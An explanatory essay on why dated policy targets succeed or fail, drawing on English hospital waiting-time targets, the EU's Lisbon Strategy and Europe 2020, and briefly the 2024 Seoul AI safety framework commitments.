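# Why dated national technology targets fail, and what this means for AI strategies and AI safety commitments

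## What a dated numerical target is and how it can end

A dated target is a number or result that a government or company promises to reach by a stated date. Governments set such targets for research spending, factory output, hospital waits and carbon emissions, and in recent years AI companies have set them for safety work. Some governments and companies reach their targets, while others miss them, move the date, change the measure or stop mentioning the subject.

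Dated targets range from broad economic goals to promises to publish a document. The European Council's *Presidency Conclusions* (2000), agreed in Lisbon in March 2000, gave the European Union a decade to become "the most competitive and dynamic knowledge-based economy in the world". In May 2024 sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies on which severe risks they test their models for and how they respond to the results. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) set the deadline as the next AI summit, due in France early in 2025. In February 2025 one of the sixteen, Elon Musk's company xAI (2025), published a draft that applied only to future models "not currently in development" and promised an updated version within three months. It published that version on 20 August, about three months late.

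Although the Lisbon goal covered the economies of fifteen countries and the Seoul promise called for a document that each company could write by itself, both have the same parts.

### The parts of a target

A complete dated target has a level, a date, an indicator (the statistic that measures progress), an owner who answers for the result, an instrument (a law, budget, subsidy or other means of pursuing the target) and a consequence for missing it. Few targets have all six. The English health service's campaign against long hospital waits did, and *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) examines it. From 2000 the government set a maximum wait for planned inpatient treatment and cut it year by year. Officials checked progress monthly and published the results. Managers of poorly performing hospitals could lose their jobs, while successful managers gained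 more freedom to run their hospitals.

| Part | English hospital waits, 2000–2005 | Lisbon goal, 2000 | Seoul promise, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | No patient waiting over 18 months, then 15, 12, 9 and 6 | "Most competitive" economy; no number | A published safety framework |
| Date | End of March each year, then December 2005 | 2010 | AI summit in France, February 2025 |
| Indicator | Patients on the active waiting list | None yet; ministers had to report on some by the end of 2000 | Whether a document existed |
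| Owner | Hospital managers | Heads of government, jointly | Each company |
| Instrument | Staff, beds and operating time | Mainly national policies | The company's own staff |
| Consequence | Dismissal or more autonomy | Yearly review at a spring summit | No penalty |

The Lisbon goal relied largely on the open method of coordination, an EU procedure in which member states agree on common goals and compare results but keep their powers. The Seoul promise was a voluntary commitment, which no law requires its maker to keep. A target is binding when a legislature writes it into law and attaches a penalty or other legal consequence to missing it.

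The last row of the table matters because Scotland and Wales also had waiting-time targets in these years, but neither published anything like England's ranking of hospitals. According to *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, the Welsh government tolerated breaches without publicising them, and managers came to believe that the system rewarded failure.

### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

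Targets also differ in what they count. HM Treasury (2013), in a guide it wrote with the UK's public auditors and statisticians, distinguishes inputs, outputs and outcomes, using examples from health care. Inputs are resources, such as doctors, nurses and scanners. Outputs are what an organisation produces with them, such as operations. Outcomes are the effects people want, such as longer lives. In research policy, money spent on laboratories is an input, patents are an output and faster economic growth is an outcome. In AI safety, the equivalents would be the computing power a company gives its safety researchers, the safety framework it publishes and how much harm its models cause.

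The Treasury advises giving priority to outcomes because they are the purpose of the work, but warns that they may take years to appear and that it may be impossible to tell how much the organisation contributed to them. An input target avoids most of these problems because its owner can usually meet it by spending, but meeting it doesn't show whether the spending did any good.

### Five endings

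A target is *met* when its indicator reaches the stated level by the stated date, under the definitions that applied when the owner announced it. For example, English hospitals had a 12-month limit on waits for the end of March 2003, and they reported virtually nobody waiting longer than that at that date.

A target is *missed and admitted* when its owner fails to meet it and says so. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020. Of the 88 that missed their targets, 78 had sustainability reports the researchers could find, and only 26 of those acknowledged the failure.

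A *postponed* target keeps its aim but gets a later date. Its owner may announce the new date or just deliver late, as xAI did with its update.

A target is *redefined* when its owner keeps the date but changes the wording or the measure, so that a miss can count as a hit. In spring 2020 the British health secretary, Matt Hancock, promised 100,000 coronavirus tests a day by 30 April and then declared success. According to *Using targets to improve public services*, a study by the Institute for Government, a London think tank, the government reached that number only by encouraging tests of low-priority cases and changing what counted as a test.

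*Quiet abandonment* is the hardest ending to spot, because the owner stops reporting or mentioning the target before anyone says it was missed. England's 1992 *Health of the Nation* strategy aimed to reduce heart disease, cancer and other major causes of illness. *Learning From the European Experience of Using Targets to Improve Population Health* cites an evaluation that found the strategy's influence on policy documents peaked in 1993 and its effect on local policy was negligible by 1997.

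A target can end in more than one way at once. Finnair both postponed and quietly abandoned its 2020 emissions target. When the target fell due, the airline's financial statements did not mention it and offered new goals for 2025 and 2045, according to the Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). Companies that stop mentioning a target have not always failed to meet it. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, 320 companies, 31% of the total, let their targets disappear. Among those with targets for absolute emissions, 63% would have missed them, so more than a third would have met their targets but did not report it. Some had moved on to more ambitious goals.

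### Credit now, cost later

The benefits of announcing a target come immediately, while any penalty for missing it comes years later. Jiang and colleagues looked for both effects among companies with 2020 targets. After companies announced their targets, media sentiment about them and their environmental scores from two rating agencies improved, but share prices did not react. When companies missed their targets, the researchers found no significant change in share prices, media sentiment or ratings, and no significant rise in shareholder proposals on the environment.

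The press covered only three of the 88 failures (FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear), and all three companies had already admitted them in their own reports. Around the time the articles appeared, Kraft Heinz's shares fell about 6% and FedEx's about 4%, relative to what the market would predict. Both companies faced environmental shareholder proposals the next year. Two companies are weak evidence, but a manager who read the study would conclude that admitting a missed target is riskier than no longer mentioning it.

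A politician who sets a dated target may leave a successor to answer for missing it. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) announced the Seoul promises with a proud quotation from the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, whose government left office before the companies' deadline. Media pressure can also determine the number. Nickson (2020), in *Testing targets can miss the point*, called the 100,000-test target and its date arbitrary and media-driven.

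Credit is probably not the only motive for setting a target. The Institute for Government's *Using targets* (2024), a guide for ministers, recommends targets as a clear way to tell the people who run a service what the government cares about. A target can do this even if its number is arbitrary.

### Gaming and Goodhart's law

In the 1980s the British government tried to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply, and failed. The economist Charles Goodhart concluded from the episode that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials start using it to steer behaviour, which is now known as Goodhart's law. People behave differently once they know someone will use their figures to control them.

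Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's measured is what matters*, examined how managers game targets in the English health service, where from 2001 the government gave hospitals and ambulance services public star ratings based on their performance against targets. They took three categories of gaming from studies of Soviet planning. The ratchet effect occurs when planners base next year's target on this year's output, so managers learn not to beat the target by much. The threshold effect occurs when a single pass mark gives those above it no reason to keep exceeding it. Output distortion occurs when managers reach a target by neglecting work that isn't measured.

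English ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Accurate records would show the number of responses falling gradually as the minutes pass, but some services' records showed a spike at eight minutes and very few responses just after it. Inspectors found evidence that a third of services had "corrected" their times. Hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours, and some left patients queuing outside in ambulances until staff were confident of meeting the limit. Official figures for 2004/05 put the share of patients dealt with in four hours at 96%, while the inspectors' survey of patients put it at 77%. In the worst case, an eye clinic met its target for new appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-ups, which the target did not cover, and 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

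Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the reported improvement was genuine, since nobody audited the figures systematically and the organisations being assessed supplied many of them. They wanted to keep targets but add independent audits of the data, in-person inspections and some randomness in the monitoring so that managers could not prepare for it.

### Targets without control

HM Treasury also asks that a measure be attributable, meaning that the organisation can influence the result and that everyone knows who is accountable for it. Hospital targets met this test reasonably well, because managers decided whom to admit and how to use their beds, though they had little control over how many patients family doctors referred. The *Health of the Nation* targets did worse, because ministers in London launched them, while the local health authorities that had to act on them thought waiting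 times and budgets were more pressing.

Those who set a target have less control over outcomes than over inputs, and less still when the target is a rank or a share. Europe could have become more competitive every year after 2000 and still missed the Lisbon goal, because its rank also depended on the United States and Japan.

### Judging a target by its result

Whether an owner met a target is a separate question from whether the target did any good, which depends on what would have happened without it. A government can meet a target by doing nothing if the trend was already heading there, or miss an ambitious one after changing a great deal.

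The ambulance target is an example of the second possibility. The 75% target had existed since 1996, but in 1999–2000 some services still managed only 40%. After the star ratings made it a key target, the worst service in England was at nearly 70% by the end of 2002–03, which still counted as a miss. Gaming accounted for some of the gain, but probably not all of it.

To measure an effect properly, researchers need something to stand in for the missing world. Propper and colleagues used Scotland. Until 1999 the UK government set health policy for both countries. After that England adopted its tough waiting-time regime and Scotland did not. The researchers took the change in English waits and subtracted the change in Scottish waits, a method called difference-in-differences:

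effect of the target = (England after − England before) − (Scotland after − Scotland before)

Subtracting the change in Scotland removes whatever affected both countries alike. This leaves a fall of 13 days in the average wait and a much larger fall in the longest waits, with no apparent loss of emergency care or quality. Hospitals did take some patients off the lists, temporarily or permanently, apparently without harming their health.

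*Space, place and (waiting) time* cites less favourable research, in which hospitals met the targets by treating the longest waiters ahead of people in more urgent need. Propper and colleagues looked for such reordering and found none. Their evidence is stronger because they compared England with Scotland, but the comparison isolates the effect of the targets only if nothing else differed between the two countries, and England's campaign began alongside a large increase in health funding.

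The four-hour emergency target shows why targets shouldn't be quickly judged successes or failures. Hospitals gamed it, but the Institute for Government's *Covid-hit public services could be further disrupted by government targets* credits it with a 14% reduction in the proportion of patients dying within 30 days of an emergency visit.

National targets can seldom be tested against a similar place that had no target. There was no second European Union without a Lisbon goal, for example. For most large targets, evaluators have to estimate what would have happened otherwise from earlier trends, similar countries and what officials did differently because of the target. This evidence is weaker than a direct comparison, and people who confidently claim that a national target "worked" or "failed" usually skip this analysis.

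Famous failures are a poor sample to learn from. Someone who gathered missed emissions targets from newspapers would find three large companies that had admitted missing theirs, and none of the 633 companies, 61% of the total, that met theirs. Jiang and colleagues found no link between how ambitious a target was and whether it failed, but someone who saw only the failures might well blame excessive ambition. A feature that failed targets share, such as a round number or a distant date, does not explain the failures if successful targets share it too. The cases that follow therefore include targets that governments and companies met.

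## The Lisbon Strategy, 2000 to 2010

The leaders of the European Union's fifteen member states agreed on the Lisbon Strategy, a ten-year programme of economic reform, in Lisbon in March 2000. The European Council, where these leaders meet, called the economic outlook the best for a generation. Chiattelli's *The Reform of the Lisbon Strategy's Governance Framework* attributes their ambition partly to the technology boom. But more than 15 million Europeans were still out of work, and the United States had used its lead in information technology to outgrow all but the best European economies.

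### What the leaders promised

The goal of becoming the world's most competitive knowledge-based economy had no number attached, but the leaders set out several figures alongside it. They aimed to raise the employment rate, the share of working-age people who have a job, from an average of 61% to "as close as possible to 70%" by 2010, and the rate for women from 51% to more than 60%. They also called growth of around 3% a year a realistic prospect if governments carried out the reforms and the wider economy stayed sound. A few days before the summit, a British minister told Parliament that the UK had cautioned its partners against EU-level growth targets (Hansard, 2000).

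The research target came two years later, in March 2002, when the leaders met in Barcelona and agreed to increase spending on research and innovation "with the aim of approaching 3% of GDP by 2010". They wanted two-thirds of the new money to come from the private sector. *Research and frontier technologies, education* (Times Higher Education, 2002) reprints the text. The EU later kept the 3% target in its next ten-year strategy, Europe 2020. The leaders also adopted an employment target of 50% for people aged 55 to 64, an interim employment target of 67% for 2005 and a set of environmental goals.

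The European Commission's *Lisbon Strategy evaluation document* (2010) treats 70% and 3% as headline targets with a 2010 deadline, although phrases such as "as close as possible" and "approaching" would have let the leaders argue that they had never promised either number. It treats the growth figure as an assumption about what the reforms would bring.

The leaders did not directly control either headline target, employment or research spending. Employment is an outcome that depends on wages, company hiring and the business cycle as well as on policy. Research spending is an input, but companies had to supply most of the money. The leaders acknowledged in Lisbon that success would rely mainly on the private sector and that the Union could only act as a catalyst.

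They did control some of the smaller promises, which had earlier deadlines. They wanted every school to have internet access by the end of 2001, a plan for integrating financial markets to be in force by 2005, and a "Community patent", a single patent valid across the whole Union, to be available by the end of 2001. The patent needed only an agreement among governments, not economic growth or private money.

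### How the open method was meant to work

Much of the programme lay outside the EU's legal powers. Governments kept control of their labour markets, pensions, schools and most of their research budgets, and had no wish to hand them over. The open method of coordination was a way to pursue common goals without doing so. António Guterres, the Portuguese prime minister who hosted the summit, called it "a true revolution in our working methods", according to the Brussels news service Agence Europe. The leaders described four steps:

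1. The Union sets guidelines, with timetables for the short, medium and long term.
2. It chooses indicators and compares countries with the best performers in the world.
3. Each government turns the guidelines into its own targets and measures, allowing for national differences.
4. Governments monitor, evaluate and review one another's progress at regular intervals.

For employment, the leaders agreed on a target of 70% for the Union as a whole and asked each government to consider a national target. Every year each government reported on its progress, and the Commission commented on the report. The leaders then met in the spring to discuss the results. A government that lagged behind faced no fine or loss of funds. The only pressure on it was embarrassment, first in front of other leaders and then, through the press, in front of its own voters.

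In an early 2010 article on the economics site VoxEU, the economist Charles Wyplosz recalls that the Commission's first reports were pointed and precise. Heads of government found them humiliating, and the Commission was soon invited to be more diplomatic. Wyplosz thinks this was bound to happen, since summits are short, draw intense media attention and give politicians little reason to criticise each other or admit mistakes.

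The number of indicators also grew. By 2004 there were more than a hundred, so almost any country could rank first on at least one. Many governments treated the yearly documents as paperwork. The Commission concluded in 2010 that most governments had used the open method as "a reporting device" and had not developed policy with it. A 2008 evaluation of its use in research policy, which the Commission cites, found that governments had learned from each other but had coordinated little.

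### The Kok report

The leaders knew early on that the strategy was in trouble. At Barcelona, the European Council (2002) reported important successes but also areas where progress had been too slow, and said it wanted to simplify the programme. A year later the leaders wrote that reaching 70% employment would take far-reaching change. In March 2004 they asked the Commission to set up an independent review under Wim Kok, a former Dutch prime minister. His thirteen-member group, which included company executives, trade union leaders, economists and politicians, delivered its report that November.

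The High Level Group's *Facing the challenge* (2004) predicted that the Union would seriously miss too many of its targets, though it did find progress. The employment rate in the fifteen older member states had risen from 62.5% in 1999 to 64.3% in 2003, and seven of them were on course for the interim target of 67%. Twelve countries had met the target for household internet access. But only Sweden and Finland spent more than 3% of GDP on research, and the group thought the Union might well miss the 70% employment target too.

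The group blamed "an overloaded agenda, poor coordination and conflicting priorities", and above all a lack of determined political action. It wrote that "Lisbon is about everything and thus about nothing", and that nobody was responsible because everybody was.

The group kept the goals and the deadline. Moving the date, it argued, would tell governments that the matter was less urgent. It wanted to change the pressure on governments in three ways:

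- Each government would write a national action programme and debate it with its parliament, employers and unions.
- The Commission would drop the hundred-odd indicators and publish a yearly league table of all 25 members on 14 of them, which ranged from output per head to greenhouse gas emissions. It would praise the countries at the top and castigate those at the bottom, a practice the group called "naming, shaming and faming".
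- The EU would shift its budget towards the strategy's priorities and look into financial rewards for governments that made progress.

Zgajewski and Hajjar (2005), in *The Lisbon Strategy*, thought that the group had avoided the hard questions. They point out that it never doubted the goals, the breadth of the programme or the open method itself, and that it found only that governments lacked political will, without saying much about why.

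### The relaunch of 2005

The leaders welcomed the general message but rejected the league table. *Gemengde reacties op rapport-Kok inzake toestand van "Lissabon"*, Carter's report for EUobserver, relays a second-hand claim that the German Chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, called naming and shaming "political suicide". Schröder had reason to feel that way. According to DW, the German opposition used the Kok report that same month to blame his policies for the failure, even though the report had not ranked anyone. The Austrian chancellor, Wolfgang Schüssel, preferred to compare the EU as a whole with India, the United States and China, which would not put any single government last. France's Europe minister complained of a method that aimed to "name and blame", according to Agence Europe's *EU/Lisbon strategy* (2004).

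In February 2005 the new Commission president, José Manuel Barroso, relaunched the strategy with growth and jobs at its centre. Governments would now write three-year National Reform Programmes that followed common guidelines. From 2007 the Union also issued legally non-binding recommendations to individual countries. The Commission presented itself as a partner of the governments.

In *Last exit to Lisbon*, Pisani-Ferry and Sapir (2006) examined the new arrangement after a year and found that only one of Kok's three instruments, the national programmes, had survived. The Commission had rejected naming and shaming and almost given up comparing countries. Pisani-Ferry and Sapir suspect that this was because France and Germany, which had just weakened the EU's rules on budget deficits, did not want another source of criticism. The governments then turned down a budget proposal that would have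 greatly increased EU funding for research.

The strategy therefore depended on governments taking the programmes seriously. Pisani-Ferry and Sapir looked for signs that they did:

- The Commission had asked each country to put a member of its government in charge. Only 11 of the 25 did so, and most of the others left the work to civil servants.
- Nine governments did not involve their parliaments even at committee level.
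- Eighteen gave no indication of how they would follow up their programmes.
- On a twelve-point scale of involvement the six largest countries averaged 4.7 and the rest 6.1, so commitment was weakest where it would have made the most difference to the Union's average.
- Nineteen countries were below the 50% employment target for older workers, but only seven of them set a national target for it, in some cases a lower or later one.

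The guidelines that were supposed to simplify matters numbered 24, with no indication of which mattered most for which country.

The relaunch also quietly dropped several targets. Zgajewski and Hajjar noticed that the Commission's text expressed many good intentions on social policy and the environment but no longer set precise targets for them. Barroso was more open about this in a speech to the European Parliament, comparing the economy to a sick child who needed a father's full attention for the time being. Zgajewski and Hajjar doubted that the change would help, since they found no measure from 2000 that the social and environmental goals had blocked. By 2007 the whole strategy was getting less attention. Wanlin (2007), in *What is wrong with Lisbon?*, reports that Germany, which held the EU presidency that spring, was playing it down for fear that the missed targets had discredited it.

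### The result

In February 2010 the Commission publicly acknowledged, in an evaluation of the strategy, that the Union would miss both headline targets. The employment rate had risen from 62% in 2000 to 66% in 2008, then fallen in the economic crisis. Research spending had risen from 1.82% of GDP to 1.9%. These figures cover all 27 countries that belonged to the EU by then, so enlargement does not distort the comparison.

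| Indicator | Target for 2010 | 2003, 25 countries | 2008, 27 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment rate | 70% | 62.9% | 65.9% |
| Employment rate, women | Over 60% | 55.1% | 59.1% |
| Employment rate, ages 55–64 | 50% | 40.2% | 45.6% |
| Research spending, share of GDP | 3% | 1.9% | 1.9% |

The figures for 2003 come from the High Level Group and those for 2008 from the Commission. The employment rate for women came within one percentage point of its target before the crisis, and the rate for older workers rose by more than five points in five years. These are large changes for employment rates, which usually move slowly.

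The Commission also criticised the leaders for setting too many targets, and for applying them to the Union as a whole without giving each country a share. Some governments had already passed a target when the leaders set it, while others could not realistically reach it in time. Neither group had much reason to try harder, and the Commission thought this had weakened their sense that the strategy was theirs.

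Over the ten years of the strategy, the EU hardly measured its progress towards becoming the most competitive economy in the world. The Commission admitted that there had been little effort to compare the EU with its main trading partners. The Centre for European Reform, a London think tank that broadly supported the programme, graded it every year with money from corporate sponsors. *The Lisbon scorecard X* (Tilford and Whyte, 2010) gave it a final mark of C-minus. Sweden, Austria and Denmark ranked highest, and Greece, Italy and Spain were labelled "villains".

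### Was it bad luck?

The strategy did face two economic downturns. Soon after the Lisbon summit the technology bubble burst, and growth slowed in the United States and then in Europe. The attacks of September 2001 and a rise in oil prices followed. The High Level Group thought these events had trapped many governments in a cycle where weak growth made reform harder and the lack of reform kept growth weak. The second downturn was the financial crisis. In 2009 the EU's GDP fell by 4% and unemployment approached 10%.

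The strategy was off course before the crisis of 2008, as Kok's group had found in 2004. To rise steadily from 62% in 2000 to 70% in 2010, the employment rate would have had to reach about 68.4% in 2008. It reached 65.9%, at the end of a boom. If it had kept rising at the same pace for two more years without a crisis, it would have ended at about 67%, so the crisis only made the miss larger.

The slump after 2000 is a better excuse, since it came early and hurt hiring, but it should have hurt less once the economy recovered. Growth averaged around 3% in 2006 and 2007, as the leaders had hoped, and the Union added about 9.5 million jobs between 2005 and 2008, but research spending still hardly moved as a share of GDP. Countries that went through the same world slump also fared very differently. The High Level Group's data show employment rising by 1.5 percentage points a year in Spain between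 1999 and 2003 and slipping slightly in Germany, though Spain's gain owed much to a construction boom that later collapsed. Bad luck also cannot explain why governments had still not agreed in February 2010 on the Community patent, which was due at the end of 2001.

Enlargement is another excuse, but it explains only part of the shortfall. The leaders had set the 70% employment target for fifteen members, and the ten countries that joined in 2004 lowered the average rate by almost 1.5 points. Even on their own, those fifteen were well short of the target.

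### Was there a case for coordination at all?

Kok's group thought governments had lacked the will to carry out a good plan, but several economists thought the plan itself was faulty. They begin by asking why a government should reform its labour market for Europe's sake when it can do so for its own.

One possible reason to coordinate reform is that reform in one country also benefits others. When a country becomes more productive, its people buy more from their neighbours. A government that ignores this benefit will reform less than would be best for Europe as a whole, and coordination might correct that. But Wyplosz points to an opposite effect. A country that becomes more competitive puts pressure on its neighbours to catch up, so reform may spread without help from Brussels. He argues that the case for coordination is weak unless the first effect is larger. He had made this criticism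 with Guido Tabellini in a report to the French prime minister in 2004 and again in 2006, and he calls the failure "predictable and predicted".

Pisani-Ferry and Sapir were more sympathetic. They accepted two reasons for coordination and found that each suited a different part of the programme. Research has real spillovers, because knowledge does not stay in the country that pays for it, and this justifies joint action, including EU money. In employment policy the spillovers are doubtful, but governments can learn from each other, which requires only good information and frank comparison. The Lisbon method applied the same soft coordination to both. The relaunch then failed to provide what each part needed most, which was extra EU money for research and frank comparison for employment policy.

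Wanlin doubted even that countries could learn much from one another, because labour market reforms that succeed in one country often depend on its wage bargaining or benefit system, so others cannot simply copy them. In *The Lisbon strategy*, Boyer (2006) makes a similar point about growth policy in general, arguing that the most important links are between policies within one country, such as those on welfare, wages and innovation. On this view, the leaders were coordinating policy between countries when the harder task was to coordinate policies within each one.

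Reform was also politically difficult. The people who will lose from a reform know it, while the winners are scattered and often don't know that they will gain. The leaders hoped that pressure from abroad would help governments stand up to the losers, but governments still depended on their own voters to stay in office. Tilford and Whyte recall a remark by Jean-Claude Juncker, then prime minister of Luxembourg, that leaders knew what reforms they needed but not how to win elections afterwards.

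This account fits the order of events better than the others. It explains why the strategy was already failing in 2004, before the financial crisis, and why it did not recover when growth did. It also explains the lack of will that Kok's group had observed. At the November 2004 summit the leaders rejected a chance to put more pressure on themselves, as one would expect if that pressure could only lose them votes.

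Nobody tried the league table, so it is harder to say whether it would have worked. Riccardi's *Health of Lisbon strategy remains worrying* notes that the EU already graded its members on how they applied internal-market law, and that governments tried to earn good marks. But Kok's group found that only five countries had exceeded the target for turning those directives into national law, which EU law required all of them to do. If governments were slow to meet legal obligations that the Commission was already grading, a ranking on voluntary goals would probably have had a modest effect.

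### The defence

The Commission acknowledged the missed targets but thought it "too simplistic" to conclude that the strategy had failed. It argued that Lisbon had made research, jobs, small business and energy priorities in every member state. In 20 countries research took a larger share of the government budget in 2007 than in 2000. The idea of "flexicurity", which combines easier hiring and firing with better support for people between jobs, had spread between countries. Some governments had used the recommendations from Brussels to win arguments at home.

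Boyer noted in 2006 that people's verdicts on Lisbon depended on their profession. Economists looked at inputs and results, such as research spending, growth and jobs, and tended to see a clear failure. Political scientists and sociologists looked at the method and were far more positive. They conceded that many national plans were for show, but they also saw officials beginning to think about their problems in new ways. The two groups' time horizons also differed. Boyer observes that ten years is a long time in macroeconomics but may be only the start of an institutional change.

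The defence is plausible, but it comes from the institution that ran much of the strategy. It also counts a shift in national priorities as success, a standard the leaders did not set in 2000, when they promised jobs and growth by 2010. The Commission conceded that it could not always show a causal link between the reforms and the jobs. Governments might also have turned to research and pensions without Lisbon, because of ageing populations and competition from Asia.

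Tilford and Whyte suspected that most countries' reforms would have looked much the same without the strategy. They reasoned that if common goals had been steering EU members, their policies would have grown more similar to one another than to those of other rich countries, and this had not happened. They allowed for a modest influence in some smaller states.

In *Have euro area and EU economic governance worked?*, European Central Bank economists Ioannou and Stracca (2011) tried to measure the strategy's effect. They applied difference-in-differences, the method used in the English and Scottish hospital study, to more than 30 countries, some of them outside the EU, and found no significant benefit to economic performance. This is weaker evidence than the hospital study, because countries outside the EU resemble its members less closely than Scotland resembles England, and because the euro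 arrived at about the same time as Lisbon. The study could also have missed a small gain. It measured economic results, so it does not show whether Lisbon changed how governments think.

The best evidence in the strategy's favour comes from governments' narrower promise to make it possible to set up a company within a week. By 2010 the EU average was eight days, at a cost of €417. The Commission found that countries learned more from each other when the aim was this clear and when both technical experts and politicians took part. Clarity was probably not enough by itself, since the promise of a Community patent was just as clear and was not kept. Each government could shorten its own registration procedure, but the patent needed all of them to agree.

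## Europe 2020 and the target of spending 3% of GDP on research

In 2010, as the Lisbon Strategy ended, EU leaders adopted another ten-year plan, Europe 2020, with far fewer goals. It had five headline targets, on employment, research, climate and energy, education, and poverty (European Commission, 2014). The climate and energy target had three numbers and the education target had two, so governments had eight numbers to reach by 2020.

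Under the Lisbon Strategy, governments could choose whether to set national targets alongside the EU-wide ones. Under Europe 2020, every government was asked to set them. National targets for the employment rate ranged from 59% in Croatia to 80% in Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden, according to an annex to the European Commission's review. The UK set none. Malta chose 62.9% and had already reached it by 2012, while Spain, Greece, Bulgaria and Hungary were each more than ten percentage points short of their targets.

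Governments faced much the same pressure as before on most of the targets. The Commission followed their progress through the European Semester, a yearly cycle of reports and recommendations on economic policy, and a government that fell behind on jobs or research faced no penalty. The exceptions were emissions and renewable energy, where EU laws passed in 2009 required each country to do its share. The same governments pursued all eight targets over the same ten years and through the same recession, but had bound themselves by law to only some of them.

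### The results

The targets in the table come from the European Commission's list. Most of the results come from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. The emissions figure is a European Environment Agency estimate, reported by the Belgian research centre EnergyVille.

| Target for 2020 | Result | Backing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of people aged 20–64 in work | About 72% | Coordination | Missed |
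| 3% of GDP spent on research | 2.3% | Coordination | Missed |
| Greenhouse gas emissions 20% below 1990 | 31% below | Binding law | Met |
| 20% of energy from renewable sources | 22.1% | Binding law | Met |
| Energy use 20% below an earlier forecast | About 6% under the limit | Some binding measures, no binding national targets | Met |
| Under 10% of people aged 18–24 leaving education early | 9.9% | Coordination | Met |
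| 40% of people aged 30–34 with a degree | 41% | Coordination | Met |
| 20 million fewer people at risk of poverty or exclusion | 11.3 million fewer (2010 to 2019) | Coordination | Missed |

The raw numbers make the poverty result look better than it was. The EU promised to cut the number of people at risk of poverty or social exclusion from 116 million to 96 million, as Bruegel's *The EU’s poverty reduction efforts should not aim at the wrong target* explains. Eurostat counted 96.5 million in 2020, according to BM.GE's *One in Five People in the EU at Risk of Poverty* (2021). The two figures are not comparable, because the 116 million included people in the UK, which left the EU in January 2020, and because Eurostat had changed its definition of deprivation. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Share of people at risk of poverty or social exclusion* (2021) follows the same 27 countries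 under the old definition and finds a fall of 11.3 million.

The indicator also made this target hard to reach. It counts people in households with very little paid work, people who cannot afford a list of basic things, and people whose income is below 60% of the median in their own country. If everyone's income rose by a tenth, that income threshold would rise by a tenth too, and nobody would cross it. The recession then increased the total. Bruegel (2017), a Brussels think tank, found that the number of people at risk rose by 6.3 million between 2008 and 2012 and fell by only 4.7 million over the next three years, leaving it higher in 2015 than in 2008.

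### Did binding law make the difference?

Governments met both of the targets they had written into binding law, but only two of the five they had left to coordination. The European University Institute's *Europe 2020* found the same pattern halfway through the strategy, when only the environmental indicators were on course.

The EU's emissions trading system covered power stations and heavy industry. Under it, a company must hand in one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits, and the number of new allowances shrinks each year. A company that hands in too few pays a fine of €100 for each missing allowance and still owes the allowance. For transport, buildings and farming, each government had a national limit. If it exceeded that limit, the EU deducted 108% of the excess from its limit for the next year.

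Renewable energy had its own law, a 2009 directive that set each country's share according to its starting point and potential, as BUILD UP's *EU overachieves 2020 renewable energy target* describes. A government that fell short could pay another for its surplus, which then counted towards the buyer's share on paper. Agence Europe's *EU has exceeded its 2020 renewable energy target, confirms Eurostat* reports that every country except France met its national target, some by buying surpluses.

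Two out of two against two out of five is a very small sample, and some targets were easier to meet than others. The Eurostat table in *A broader picture of the headline indicators of the Europe 2020 strategy* (L24) shows that emissions were already 16.3% below their 1990 level by 2009. About four-fifths of the targeted cut had therefore happened before the strategy began, partly because industry in eastern Europe collapsed after 1990 and partly because of the 2009 recession.

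The same table allows a rough test of the others. Suppose that each indicator had kept moving after 2009 at its average pace from 2005 to 2009:

| Indicator | 2005 | 2009 | 2020 at the same pace | Target | Actual 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable energy | 8.5% | 11.6% | 20.1% | 20% | 22.1% |
| Employment | 68.0% | 69.0% | 71.8% | 75% | About 72% |
| Research | 1.82% | 2.01% | 2.5% | 3% | 2.3% |

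To meet the renewables target, governments had to continue the existing trend, while the employment and research targets required progress about twice as fast as before. Employment ended up almost exactly on its old trend, and research fell below its own. This test is crude because the trends cover only four years and end in 2009, during a recession. The recession cut GDP and energy use, which raised the shares going to research and coming from renewables. Continuing the renewables trend also cost money, because governments were paying for much of the growth through subsidies.

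The degree target was also easy because people aged 30 to 34 in 2020 had been 20 to 24 in 2010, so many of them were already students or graduates when the leaders adopted the strategy. Governments could still influence how many people dropped out or started late, but earlier decisions about university places had determined much of the result.

The pandemic helped some targets and hurt others. EnergyVille reports that emissions fell by 4% in 2019 and 10% in 2020, and that the Environment Agency could not say how much of the 2020 drop was due to Covid-19. But the emissions target had already been met before the pandemic. Emissions in 2020 were 69% of the 1990 level after the 10% fall, so in 2019 they must have been about 77%, or some 23% lower than in 1990. The renewables share was just under 20% in 2019, and a normal year's growth would probably have been enough to meet that target.

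The EU's success on energy efficiency is doubtful. In 2019 the 27 countries were still using about 3% more energy than the target allowed, and they met it in 2020, when factories closed and people stayed at home. According to Icon's *New report examines progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals*, which summarises Eurostat, the low consumption of 2020 is expected to be temporary. Energy efficiency also had the weakest legal backing of the climate targets.

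The employment rate fell in 2020. Eurostat's *How is the European Union progressing towards its Europe 2020 targets* (2019) had called the employment target "within reach" if employment kept growing at the same pace. The Employment Committee and Social Protection Committee's *Assessment of the Europe 2020 Strategy* also judged it close, but thought the poverty target unlikely to be met. The employment rate was about 73% before the pandemic, so even another good year would have left the 27 countries short of the target. The departure of the UK, which had a higher employment rate than the average member state, also lowered the figure a little.

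The biggest problem with the comparison is that governments chose which targets to make binding. They had agreed on the climate goals in 2007, three years before Europe 2020, and knew they could meet them with a carbon price, subsidies for wind and solar power, and rules for electricity grids. No government had comparable tools for making companies hire people or build laboratories. Because the targets with legal force also had the best tools, eight cases are too few to separate the effects of legal force and better tools.

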